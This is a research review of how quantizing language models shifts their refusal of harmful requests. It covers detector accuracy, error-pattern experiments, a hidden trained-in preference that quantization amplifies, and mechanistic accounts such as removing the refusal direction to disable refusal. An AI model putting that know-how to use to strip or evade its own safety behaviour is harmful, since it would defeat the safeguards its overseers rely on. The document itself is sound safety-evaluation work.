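A keyword list can also detect a real loss. When Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts from the official HarmBench set, both the keyword list and the classifier showed a 4.5-point drop in refusal.

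The experiment also includes a small test of weight quantization alone. With the full cache, 4-bit weights left Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate at 99.0% by keywords and 99.5% by the classifier, both slightly higher than at 16 bits. Refusal was so close to 100% that the test could detect a loss but not a gain.

### What remains of the 51-row audit

Kadadekar's audit used both a keyword list and a judge. *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), from Banterhearts, the research project behind the audit, gives refusal rates for individual builds. Each rate covers 220 prompts, 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks. The losses that define the hidden-danger builds come from the keyword list, and most are smaller by the judge's labels.

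| Build | Refusal lost, keywords (points) | Refusal lost, judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 68.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | 55.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | 15.9 | no figure |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | 12.3 | no figure |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | 12.3 | 3.7 |
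| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near case) | 11.4 | 8.4 |

Five of the nine hidden-danger builds still lose more than 20 points by the judge's labels. The two GGUF builds and the near case fall below the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar and the technical report also list maximum judge-measured changes of 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, both larger than any in the table. These may belong to the 7B builds, for which the report gives no separate judge figures.

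The keyword list measured refusals poorly for several models. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a companion analysis, shows a gap of more than 20 points between the keyword list and the judge in 23 of its 51 rows. The gap is widest for Mistral-7B, at up to 65 points in Kadadekar's paper and 71 in the technical reports. At 8 bits, the keyword list counted 23.6% of Mistral's replies as refusals, while the judge counted 91.3%.

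The keyword list missed a larger share of Mistral's refusals in Q2_K than at 8 bits, even though its gap from the judge stayed between 64 and 71 points at every GGUF precision. If the judge is right and the keyword list makes no false matches, the list caught 26% of refusals at 8 bits and 15% in Q2_K. Had it still caught 26% in Q2_K, the 8.4-point loss that the judge found would have shown up as a fall of about 2 points. The list measured a fall of 11 points. The other 9 points come from the list missing more refusals, so the two detectors give similar losses here largely by coincidence.

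The keyword and judge results differ most for Llama 3.2 1B in Q2_K, which did not count as a hidden danger. Its refusal rate fell 56.8 points when measured by keywords and 2.3 points when measured by the judge. Banterhearts suggests that low-precision builds produce unusual refusals or garbled text that the keyword list can't match.

The judge may have low specificity, meaning that it labels too many replies as refusals, which would make the measured safety loss smaller than the real one. It labelled every reply from Llama 3.2 3B's GGUF builds as a refusal, even at 2 bits. The small judged loss for Llama 3.2 1B in Q3_K_S could therefore be an underestimate, just as the keyword loss could be an overestimate.

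Banterhearts also changed judges partway through. Qwen 2.5 7B labelled the first batch of replies, and Gemma 3 12B labelled the later ones and relabelled some of the earlier ones. Based on the label counts, the Llama GGUF replies, including those of the 16-bit originals, appear to have kept Qwen's labels, while the Llama AWQ and GPTQ replies appear to have Gemma's. Part of the judged loss in those four AWQ and GPTQ builds may therefore come from the change of judge, though the keyword list, which stayed the same, also recorded losses of more than 20 points in all four. The Phi-2 comparison is unaffected because Gemma labelled both the original and the GPTQ build.

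Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies from all 51 rows. Sonnet agreed with the primary judge on 89.9% of the labels (kappa 0.87), and all ten flagged builds remained flagged. Most disagreements were over harmful content with disclaimers, which Sonnet counted as compliance more often than the primary judge did.

This check supports the ten flags less than it appears to. Three of the flagged builds don't reach the 10-point threshold by the first judge's labels. Their flags depend on the keyword list, and relabelling by another judge can't test a keyword count. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether the judges' errors change with quantization. Nobody has checked the audit's labels against human ones.

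### Which losses survive?

The five large AWQ and GPTQ losses remain when a different detector is used, but no detector can correct for a difference in how the replies were produced. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in different software from the originals. Banterhearts reports using the same prompt templates in both, but Phi-2's most common opening changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify", which looks like a model continuing a document instead of replying in a chat. Rounding or a difference in how the software formats the request could cause that.

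Llama 3.2 1B gives the clearest reason to doubt the measured losses. In the audit, the refusal rate measured by keyword matching fell by more than 60 points in its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds. When Abbas and colleagues quantized a model of the same name to 4-bit NF4 and ran the original and quantized versions in the same software, refusal fell by 0.4 points. The results don't directly contradict each other, because NF4 is a different method and Abbas and colleagues used no jailbreak prompts, but they make it unlikely that 4-bit rounding alone causes such a large drop in this model's refusals.

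AWQ also did little harm in a larger experiment. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ. Six judge models labelled about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest at full precision, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Using six judges reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, but all six could still make the same mistakes.

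Prasad and Pal found that sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is picked, posed a larger risk than quantization. For vulnerable models at a temperature of 1.0, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. A test that compares one random reply from the original model with one from the quantized model could therefore record many refusal flips that rounding did not cause.

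The best-supported losses are in the SmolLM family. Abbas and colleagues found significant losses in all three SmolLM2 models they tested, and Prasad and Pal, using a different quantization method and different judges, found their largest loss in SmolLM3-3B. Keyword errors are fairly unlikely to have affected the results from rounding the attention cache, because that study used WildGuard, which detected 95% of the refusals in Abbas and colleagues' hand-labelled sample.

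The audit's GGUF losses are much less certain, although they seemed to be its clearest evidence. They should not count as safety failures that a quality metric did not detect until people have labeled the replies. SmolLM2-1.7B in NF4 is a better example. Its refusal rate fell by 18.5 points, while its score on ambiguous BBQ questions did not change and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points. The study did not measure perplexity or KL divergence, so it is unknown whether either would have indicated the loss.

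## Does the size of the rounding error decide what happens to refusal?

Perplexity, KL divergence and bits per weight all indicate how much quantization has disturbed a model, but not whether the model will refuse more or less as a result. That would hardly matter if a given model always reacted the same way to disturbances of the same size. Someone could then test one build for refusal, learn whether the model tends to refuse more or less, and rely on perplexity for its other builds.

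Ege Kaya tested this possibility in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, a November 2026 study of three small chat models, to explain why audits disagree. For example, Kadadekar reported large losses of refusal, while Prasad and Pal found that some models resisted attacks better at 4 bits. One explanation is that refusal is sensitive to any change in the weights and the direction of its shift depends on the model, so audits disagree because they test different models. The other is that the direction depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. In that case, two builds of the same model with equally large rounding errors could differ, with one refusing more than the original and the other less, and no measure of size could distinguish them.

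### How the study worked

Kaya used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and made most of the builds with mlx-lm, a program for running language models on Apple computers. Its default 4-bit format divides the weights into groups of 64, rounds each weight to the nearest level, and uses 4.50 bits per weight, including scales. Kaya compared this format with several others, including MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M.

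The first of the two main tests used 562 harmful requests, each paired with the start of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The second used 400 adversarial prompts, written to get around refusal, and the model wrote the whole reply. Both the original and the build received every prompt. The software always chose the most probable token and stopped after 128 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each reply at least partly did what the prompt asked.

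Kaya specified the main tests in writing before collecting the data for them. The plan is a series of dated entries in a private code repository, so readers who want to check the dates have to ask for the history. Kaya had planned to measure general ability with MMLU, but instead measured how much log-perplexity rose on the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. This departure from the plan affects the comparison with perplexity.

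### What an 8-bit build changes

An 8-bit build should behave almost exactly like its original, so Kaya used 8-bit builds to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. The unaltered model produced identical text when run twice on 100 prompts, so the software itself added no randomness.

| First test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical to the original's, 8 bits | 8% | 35% | 7% |
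| Churn, 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| Net shift in harmful replies, 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Churn, 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

At 8 bits, log-perplexity changed by no more than 0.002, but most replies differed and 3% to 10% of the labels changed. The label changes nearly cancelled out, and none of the three net shifts was significant. Kaya attributes the label changes to replies that were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where a different early token can change whether the rest of the reply complies. A reply that has already begun to comply is probably near that boundary more often than a reply to a plain harmful request, so fewer labels may change in ordinary use.

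Random sampling changes about as many refusal labels as 4-bit quantization does. When Kaya turned on random sampling, the labels from two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B differed on 18.9% of prompts, and those from a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build differed on 19.4%. A count of refusal flips therefore means little without a baseline from repeated runs of the original model.

Larger models' answers to other tasks also change in both directions in nearly equal numbers, though less often. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on choosing from a fixed list of options. On 2,400 questions, llama.cpp's 8-bit format changed about 1% of the choices and Q4_K_M changed 5.8% and 3.5%. Restarting the server, changing the software or processing questions in larger batches changed at most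 0.92%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the 27-billion-parameter model's Q4_K_M build got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, but its total score fell by only six questions.

An 8-bit build is an imperfect control. Llama-3.2-3B's 8-bit build in llama.cpp complied with adversarial prompts 2.8 points less often than its original. That difference would be significant on its own, but it wasn't after Kaya corrected for the number of comparisons.

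### Two shifts in opposite directions

At 4 bits, Kaya found two shifts that stood out from this background. In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B's default build continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. Of the 101 labels that changed, 68 moved toward harm and 33 away from it. In the second test, Llama-3.2-3B's default build fulfilled 34.8% of the adversarial prompts, down from 45.0%. There, 54 labels changed toward refusal and 13 toward compliance.

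Neither model shifted significantly in the other test. For Llama-3.2-3B in the first test, 52 labels changed in each direction. A build has only one perplexity on a given text, so perplexity could not have predicted both results. Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. The study covered three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found no common direction, so its results can't predict what a larger model would do.

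The second test also shows why it matters to check results on new prompts. Kaya first tried 200 other adversarial prompts, on which Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell by 14.5 points and Qwen3-4B's rose by 10.0. On the 400 new prompts, Llama's compliance still fell by 10.3 points, but Qwen3-4B's rose by only 3.8 points, which was no longer significant after correction.

The judge missed many harmful replies. In the first test, it labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, counting the original and the 4-bit build together, compared with 38.3% in the hand labels. Many replies reached the 128-token limit soon after they began to comply. The judge tended to label a reply harmful only if the text itself contained harmful content, whereas the hand labels included any reply that had clearly started to provide it. For two of the three models, agreement between the judge and the hand labels fell below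 the minimum that Kaya had registered.

These errors probably made Qwen2.5-3B's shift look smaller than it was. By the hand labels, harmful replies rose by 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The interval is wide because Kaya labelled only 50 of the 461 pairs in which the judge had given both replies the same label. Kaya labelled all the pairs in which the judge's labels differed. In the largest group, each labelled pair stands for about 16 prompts, so a single label can change the estimate by almost 3 points. Kaya was the only annotator, but the labelling pages did not show which build had produced each reply.

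Nobody labelled the second test by hand, so the evidence for Llama-3.2-3B's shift comes only from automatic judges. Unsafe replies on that test fell by 7.2 points according to Llama Guard 3. Tripling the length limit on a sample of 150 prompts did not change the main judge's estimate.

### Likelihood beside the shifts

The table shows the rise in log-perplexity and the change in compliance. The last row is for a copy of Llama-3.2-3B that Kaya made by adding only half of the rounding error to each weight, which no real quantization format does.

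| Build | Rise in log-perplexity (nats) | Perplexity ratio | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | 0.144 | 1.15 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | 0.265 | 1.30 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | 0.038 | 1.04 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, half the error | 0.005 | 1.005 | −5.8 |

The Qwen rows come from the first test and the Llama rows from the second. The build with the largest rise in perplexity showed no shift in refusal, and the largest shift occurred in a build whose perplexity rose much less. Kaya concludes that neither likelihood nor bits per weight ranks the builds by how much their refusal shifts.

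Within one model, likelihood predicts changes in behavior somewhat better than that conclusion suggests. Across the five mlx-lm builds of Llama-3.2-3B with both measurements, from 8 bits to MXFP4, the rank correlation between the rise in log-perplexity and the fall in compliance is 0.8, though five builds are too few for this to be significant. Across the six such builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation between the rise in log-perplexity and the rise in harmful replies is close to zero, but it is also 0.8 without the MXFP4 build.

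The exceptions are large enough to mislead someone choosing a build. Llama-3.2-3B's AWQ build raised log-perplexity by 0.032, almost as much as the default build did. However, compliance rose by 1.0 point in the AWQ build and fell by 10.3 points in the default build, even though both use the same number of bits per weight.

Q4_K_M is further evidence against relying on bits per weight. It stores 5.00 bits per weight, as does an mlx-lm build of Qwen2.5-3B with smaller groups. The mlx-lm build produced harmful replies 4.1 points more often than the original. The Q4_K_M build produced them 1.2 points less often, which is not a significant change. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of the labels, nearly as many as the default build's 18.0%, but these changes almost cancelled out. Kaya reports no comparable likelihood figure for Q4_K_M, so a smaller rounding error may explain part of the difference.

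### Would perplexity have missed a loss of safety?

The half-error copy of Llama-3.2-3B is the closest example of refusal changing while perplexity stays flat. Its perplexity rose by 0.5%, which Kaya thinks is probably too little for a perplexity check to detect. But the copy became less compliant with adversarial prompts, so it is not an example of a perplexity check missing a loss of refusals.

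The default 4-bit build of the same model refused 15.2% of harmless requests that imitated the style of the adversarial prompts, up from 9.5%, but refused ordinary harmless requests about as often as before. The increase is over-refusal, so this build did not become better at recognising harmful requests either. The result comes from an unplanned comparison that Kaya did not correct for multiple tests.

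Qwen2.5-3B's shift toward harmful replies came with a 15% rise in perplexity, which a fairly loose limit would have caught. The same limit would have rejected the model's MXFP4 build, whose refusals did not shift in the first test. That rejection would have been largely justified, because the build failed to stop and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts. In the model's half-error copy, perplexity rose only 3%, and the 2.7-point rise in harmful replies was not significant.

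The choice of text also limits the comparison. Kaya measured likelihood on the original's own replies, which favours the original, and did not measure KL or perplexity on Wikipedia text. KL might have shown the half-size error more clearly, because gains and losses can't cancel in it.

### Copies of the error

To separate the size of the error from its pattern, Kaya built altered copies of both models that had shifted. If W is a weight in the original and Ŵ is the value that the 4-bit build uses for it, the rounding error is

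E = Ŵ − W

Adding E back to the original weights at 16 bits reproduced both shifts, at +4.8 and −10.7 points. The 4-bit software was therefore not responsible for them. The other copies changed E in four ways:

- A mirrored copy uses W − E, so every weight moves just as far as in the real build but in the opposite direction. If a model reacted only to the size of a disturbance, the mirrored copy would shift the same way as the real build.
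- Shuffled copies keep the same set of errors within each group of 64 weights but assign them to different weights. They test whether it matters which weight gets which error.
- Gaussian copies replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size in each row of weights, leaving nothing of the original pattern.
- Scaled copies add half or twice the real error, which keeps the pattern and changes the size.

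| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B: rise in log-perplexity | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B: rise in log-perplexity | Llama-3.2-3B: change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three) | 0.155 to 0.180 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | 0.066 to 0.069 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three) | 0.138 to 0.178 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | 0.061 to 0.067 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
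| Half the error | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian copies shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero. The real builds differed from these averages by 5.8 and 9.1 points. The mirrored copies shifted in the opposite direction from the real builds. Neither of these shifts is significant by itself, but each clearly differs from the real build's shift. Kaya concludes that the specific rounding error determines the direction of the shift.

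Averaging the real and mirrored results gives a rough estimate of how much each model would shift whatever the sign of the error:

shift that reverses with the error = (real − mirrored) / 2

shift that does not reverse = (real + mirrored) / 2

The results are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and −7.0 and −3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B. Up to a third of Llama's shift could therefore come from a general tendency to comply less when something disturbs its weights.

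The real Qwen2.5-3B build and its mirror image have similar perplexity figures (0.144 and 0.131), but their rates of harmful replies differ by 9 points. The two Llama copies differ by 14 points in that rate, and the one with the higher rate also has the higher perplexity.

The scaled copies help explain how a noticeable shift in compliance can accompany a tiny rise in perplexity. Halving the error left about half of the compliance shift (44% for Qwen2.5-3B and 56% for Llama-3.2-3B), but only 23% and 13% of the rise in log-perplexity. Compliance changed roughly in proportion to the error, while log-perplexity changed at least as fast as the square of the error. Similarly, when the error is small, token flips grow roughly in proportion to it and KL grows roughly with its square.

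### How much can six random copies show?

The random copies of Llama-3.2-3B varied widely. Three of the six had shifts whose 95% intervals exclude zero, two toward refusal and one toward compliance. The shuffled copies averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, while the Gaussian copies averaged +2.5. Pooling the two groups, as Kaya does, gives an average near zero partly because their shifts offset each other.

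The intervals around those averages reflect variation among prompts but not among random patterns. The six Llama copies have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is 1.8 standard deviations from their average, compared with 2.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. With so few copies, it remains possible, at least for Llama, that the real rounding error is just another random pattern that happened to shift refusal far in one direction. Even then, the size of the error would not predict the direction of the shift.

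A similar experiment on a different behaviour found even wider variation. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model instructed to prefer pandas. The copies acquired the preference although the sequences never mention pandas. When asked for a favourite animal, they gave "panda" a probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for copies trained on neutral sequences.

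Masud and Shefa then quantized the models with two 4-bit methods, NF4 and Half-Quadratic Quantization (HQQ), whose errors differed in size by only about 4%. HQQ raised the probability of "panda" to between 61% and 67%, and NF4 lowered it to between 28% and 30%. At 8 bits, the preference barely changed. They also shuffled HQQ's errors in four ways. Across these shuffles, the preference measured against the neutral copies ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. One shuffle strengthened it more than HQQ did, and another weakened it more than NF4 did. Kaya used three shuffles for each model, which could easily give a misleading average.

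Refusal may be less sensitive to rounding error than this hidden preference, because developers train it directly. When Masud and Shefa trained copies on text that openly expressed a liking for pandas, the same error patterns left the preference at 0.64 to 1.19 times its original strength. But these copies had much shorter training, so smaller changes to the weights could explain their stability.

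Felicio found that compression moves the margins between tokens much as random noise does. That finding doesn't conflict with the points above, because it concerns how many token choices change, not whether the changes favour refusal. The pattern of an error can also affect ordinary abilities. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports that, when the signals at one layer were rounded, randomly flipping the signs of the errors without changing their sizes did much less damage to a model's ability to use information in its prompt than the original errors did.

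### A measurement inside the model

The error's effect on the model's internal signals might predict the direction of a shift, even if the error's size can't. Earlier research identified a direction in these signals that strongly influences whether a model refuses. Kaya measured how far each build moved the model along this direction just before the model began or continued its reply. A move toward refusal should go with less compliance.

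The default builds fit that expectation. Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal by 0.80, and its mirrored copy moved toward it by 0.13. Llama-3.2-3B moved toward refusal by 0.13, and its mirrored copy moved away by the same amount. Doubling Qwen2.5-3B's error increased the movement to 2.16, and halving the error reduced it to 0.36.

Across all the builds and altered copies, however, the measurement predicted behaviour only weakly. Its rank correlation with the change in compliance was −0.44 for 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 for 14 versions of Llama-3.2-3B (barely significant). Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 build moved 0.61 away from refusal without producing more harmful replies. The default build moved 1.42 away from refusal on the adversarial prompts, but its compliance on them did not change significantly. Compliance fell more in the copy of Llama-3.2-3B with twice the error than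 in any other version, even though that copy moved 0.33 away from refusal.

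## Why can refusal change when an average over text does not?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why perplexity and KL can miss a change in refusal. The main ones are that refusal depends on a few opening tokens or on a small part of the model's internal signals, and changes there barely affect an average over text. Most of the supporting experiments quantize the attention cache, but experiments on quantized weights have mostly failed to find the internal damage that the simplest explanations predict.

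### A few tokens decide most refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to chat models and to their base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2 7B chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but that share fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting the chat models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer raised their share of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

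An average can easily hide a change in so few tokens. Suppose a build has a KL of 0.5 at the first five tokens of a 200-token reply and 0.005 at the other 195:

(5 × 0.5 + 195 × 0.005) / 200 = 0.017

The five opening tokens contribute 72% of the total divergence, but the average divergence per token is only about half of what llama.cpp reports for Llama 3 8B in Q4_K_M. On those five tokens, the quantized build diverges more than Q2_K does on average, and Q2_K changes 29% of tokens. Encyclopedia text contains almost no refusals, so a test on Wikipedia would miss the five tokens and might give a KL divergence of 0.005.

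This shows only that quantized models could behave this way. Qi and colleagues found that KL was highest in the first few tokens, but they were comparing chat models with base models. Safety training changes the opening of a reply because that is an easy way to produce refusals, whereas rounding doesn't target the opening. A model that opens nearly every refusal with the same words may also have a wide margin on those tokens, which would make them harder to flip than most.

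*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* gives some evidence that when quantization turns a refusal into compliance, the change often starts in the first few tokens. For each refusal that became compliance with a 4-bit cache, the paper identifies the first token that differed from the original reply. In Mistral-7B, 41 of 50 such replies diverged within the first ten tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all 465 diverged at the first token, but that model's perplexity had risen several thousandfold, so almost any text would have diverged at once. The Mistral result is more informative, but it lacks a comparison with replies that stayed refusals. That comparison matters because a model that changed one token in twelve at random would diverge within ten tokens 58% of the time.

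Training also affects how much a refusal depends on the opening of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on safety examples in stages. At positions 20 to 100 of a reply, the staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. A changed opening should matter less in such a model, because the model can still refuse later in the reply.

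### A few directions in the model's activations

At each token and layer, a language model computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

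Removing the component along r from every activation stopped chat models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones.

However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, along with a core of shared features. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research that separates recognising harm from refusing, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. In all these accounts, refusal still occupies a small part of the activation space.

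The cache study uses this to explain why perplexity might miss a loss of refusals. Let h be an activation with d numbers, and let rounding add noise of variance σ² in every direction. If refusal depends on a subspace S with k dimensions, and h_S is the part of h inside it, the signal-to-noise ratios are

whole space: |h|² / (d σ²)

refusal subspace: |h_S|² / (k σ²)

The second ratio is α times the first, where

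α = (|h_S|² / k) / (|h|² / d)

α is the signal per dimension in the refusal subspace divided by the average over the whole space. If α is 0.001, the refusal signal is 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the activation as a whole. A small refusal subspace is not fragile unless the signal per dimension is unusually weak, because fewer dimensions also collect less noise.

The paper's abstract presents it as a finding that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable. However, the researchers chose α to fit the result it is supposed to explain, rather than measuring it. The appendix says that values of 0.001 to 0.01 would be consistent with the observed gap between perplexity and refusal.

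Those values are also very small. For an activation of 4,096 numbers and a single refusal direction, an α of 0.001 means that the direction carries about one four-millionth of the activation's squared length. If it carried 1%, α would be 41 and refusal would be more robust than the average signal. Later layers could amplify a very weak signal, but someone would have to measure that.

The study measured the rounding error along the refusal direction, at the layer of each model where rounding did the most damage. This error was 8.2 times larger in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B, but Qwen's total error was 4.5 times larger, so only a factor of about 1.8 comes from the error being more aligned with the refusal direction. α can't be calculated from this measurement because it covers the noise along that direction but not the signal.

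A threshold could also explain sudden collapses in refusal. Suppose a model refuses when a weighted sum of its activations exceeds a threshold, and let m be the margin by which the sum exceeds it. If rounding adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation s to the sum, the chance of losing that refusal is Φ(−m / s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing one bit roughly doubles s. If m is initially 2s, the chance of losing the refusal rises from 2% to 16% with one bit removed and to 31% with two. If many prompts have similar margins, their refusals begin to fail at about the same precision.

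Noise that is equally likely to push either way cannot explain the largest losses of refusals, because it can flip a refusal at most half the time. Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, and Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% at 2 bits. In those cases, the error must have pushed consistently away from refusal or broken the model more generally.

### One large channel can set the rounding step

The cache study's other explanation depends on how the error arises. Each position in a cached vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels have a much wider range than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the channel with the widest range sets the rounding step for all of them.

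Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 5. Three bits give eight levels, so if the channels share a scale, the step is 100 / 7 = 14.3. The smaller channel's whole range fits within one step, so rounding can erase nearly all of its variation. With its own scale, that channel would have a step of 5 / 7 = 0.71.

The study derives a formula for how much separate scales reduce the error in the refusal channels. If R is the widest range and R_c is the range of refusal channel c, then

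reduction in squared error = 1 − average(R_c²) / R²

The reduction is 99.75% when the refusal channel has a range of 5. It would be only 9.75% with a range of 95, because the shared step already suits such a channel. The formula assumes that the step is small compared with the channel's range, which is false for the range of 5, the case it is meant to explain. Correcting for this brings the reduction in that case closer to 98%, so the conclusion still holds.

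The researchers distinguish three types of failure:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on small channels that share a scale with large ones, so finer scales restore it.
- In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, so finer scales barely help.
- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each lose a little, and repairing one layer is not enough.

To tell them apart, the researchers round one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits and find the layer that loses the most refusals. They then round that layer twice, once with a shared scale and once with a scale per channel, and calculate a score:

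score = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

Qwen-2.5-7B lost 68.8% of its refusals with a shared scale and 31.2% with separate scales, which gives a score of 54.5%. A score above 70% indicates crushing by outliers, and one below 30% indicates that refusal depends on the outliers. The second comparison uses 20 prompts by default, but finding the layer takes at least 50.

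DeepSeek-7B lost 33.3% of its refusals with a shared scale and 4.2% with separate scales. This is good evidence that a shared scale in a cache can destroy refusals. The evidence for the three types is weaker. No model scored below 30%, so "outlier-as-safety" has no clear example. The researchers also inferred where refusal depends on outliers from whether finer scales helped, without independently identifying the refusal channels.

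### How well does the 20-prompt diagnostic work?

The study reports that the score predicted the right kind of fix for all nine main models and one held-out model. In most of these tests, a prediction counted as right if finer scales helped in the predicted direction. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, did not increase the loss of refusals in any of the eight models tested. A rule that always predicted an improvement would have been just as accurate.

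A better test is whether the score predicts how much finer scales help. In the published figures for KIVI at 2 bits, the rank correlation between the score and the share of lost refusals recovered is only 0.14 across the eight models. DeepSeek-7B has the second-highest score, 87.5%, but the lowest recovery, 22.1%. The correlation is higher, about 0.75 across eleven models, for a simpler fix that gives each group of 64 channels its own scale, but the score's thresholds were set using most of those models.

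Small samples also make the score unstable. Across random sets of 20 AdvBench prompts, Mistral-7B's score was 0% at the 5th percentile and 100% at the 95th. For Gemma-2-9B, 95.8% of the sets contained no lost refusals, so the score was undefined for those sets. OLMo-2-7B, the model held out for testing, also lost no refusals on its first 20 prompts and needed the full set of 63. The diagnostic then correctly predicted that grouped scales would help, and they restored all the lost refusals on 200 new prompts.

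Qwen-2.5-7B shows how an unstable score can mislead. Its score on the full AdvBench set was 74.2%, not 54.5%. By the study's rule, a score above 70% with so few damaged layers means that grouped scales are sufficient, but Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals with them, compared with 90.3% without them. Keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits reduced the loss to 1.9%, which is convincing evidence that the fault was there. However, Qwen's perplexity had also exploded, so the fault probably affected the whole model and not refusal in particular.

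One prediction of the channel account held in an unusual case. The researchers expected that mixing the channels with a mathematical rotation before rounding, which spreads out the outliers, would harm a model whose refusals depend partly on outlier channels. At 2 bits, rotation eliminated Gemma-2-9B's loss of refusals but increased Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%. At 4 bits, however, it reduced Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 78.6%.

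### Internal features can blur while perplexity improves

Weight rounding can also change a model's internals in ways that perplexity does not reflect. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, many corresponding to recognisable concepts. Duan ran the same text through a model before and after rounding its weights, then correlated each feature's values across the two runs. Features with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.9 counted as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged.

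At 7 bits, 18.7% of the active features in Gemma-2-2B were degraded and none were damaged, while perplexity improved by 5.6%. At 6 bits, 48.7% were degraded, and perplexity rose by 4.0% when Duan scored the text in separate short blocks but fell by 3.5% when the model had more preceding text.

The perplexity figures are a weak point. Before rounding, the model had a perplexity of 459 on the short blocks and 46 with more context, compared with about 6 for Llama 3 8B in llama.cpp's tables. Values that high suggest the model was running in poor conditions, where a small improvement after rounding may mean little. Duan also tested only two small models, and did not measure refusal or check whether the blurred features affected the models' behaviour.

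The study supports one part of the subspace argument, because features with weak peak signals were much more fragile. At 6 bits, only 5% of the weakest quarter of Gemma's features kept a correlation above 0.9, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter. Rounding could harm refusal early if refusal depended on weak features, but its features could just as well be among the strong ones.

### The refusal direction survives quantization

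Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that quantization barely changed the refusal direction in two Llama chat models. They quantized each model with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, and with AWQ, then compared each build's refusal direction with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was at least 0.99 in all four builds. Removing the direction still disabled refusal in the compressed models.

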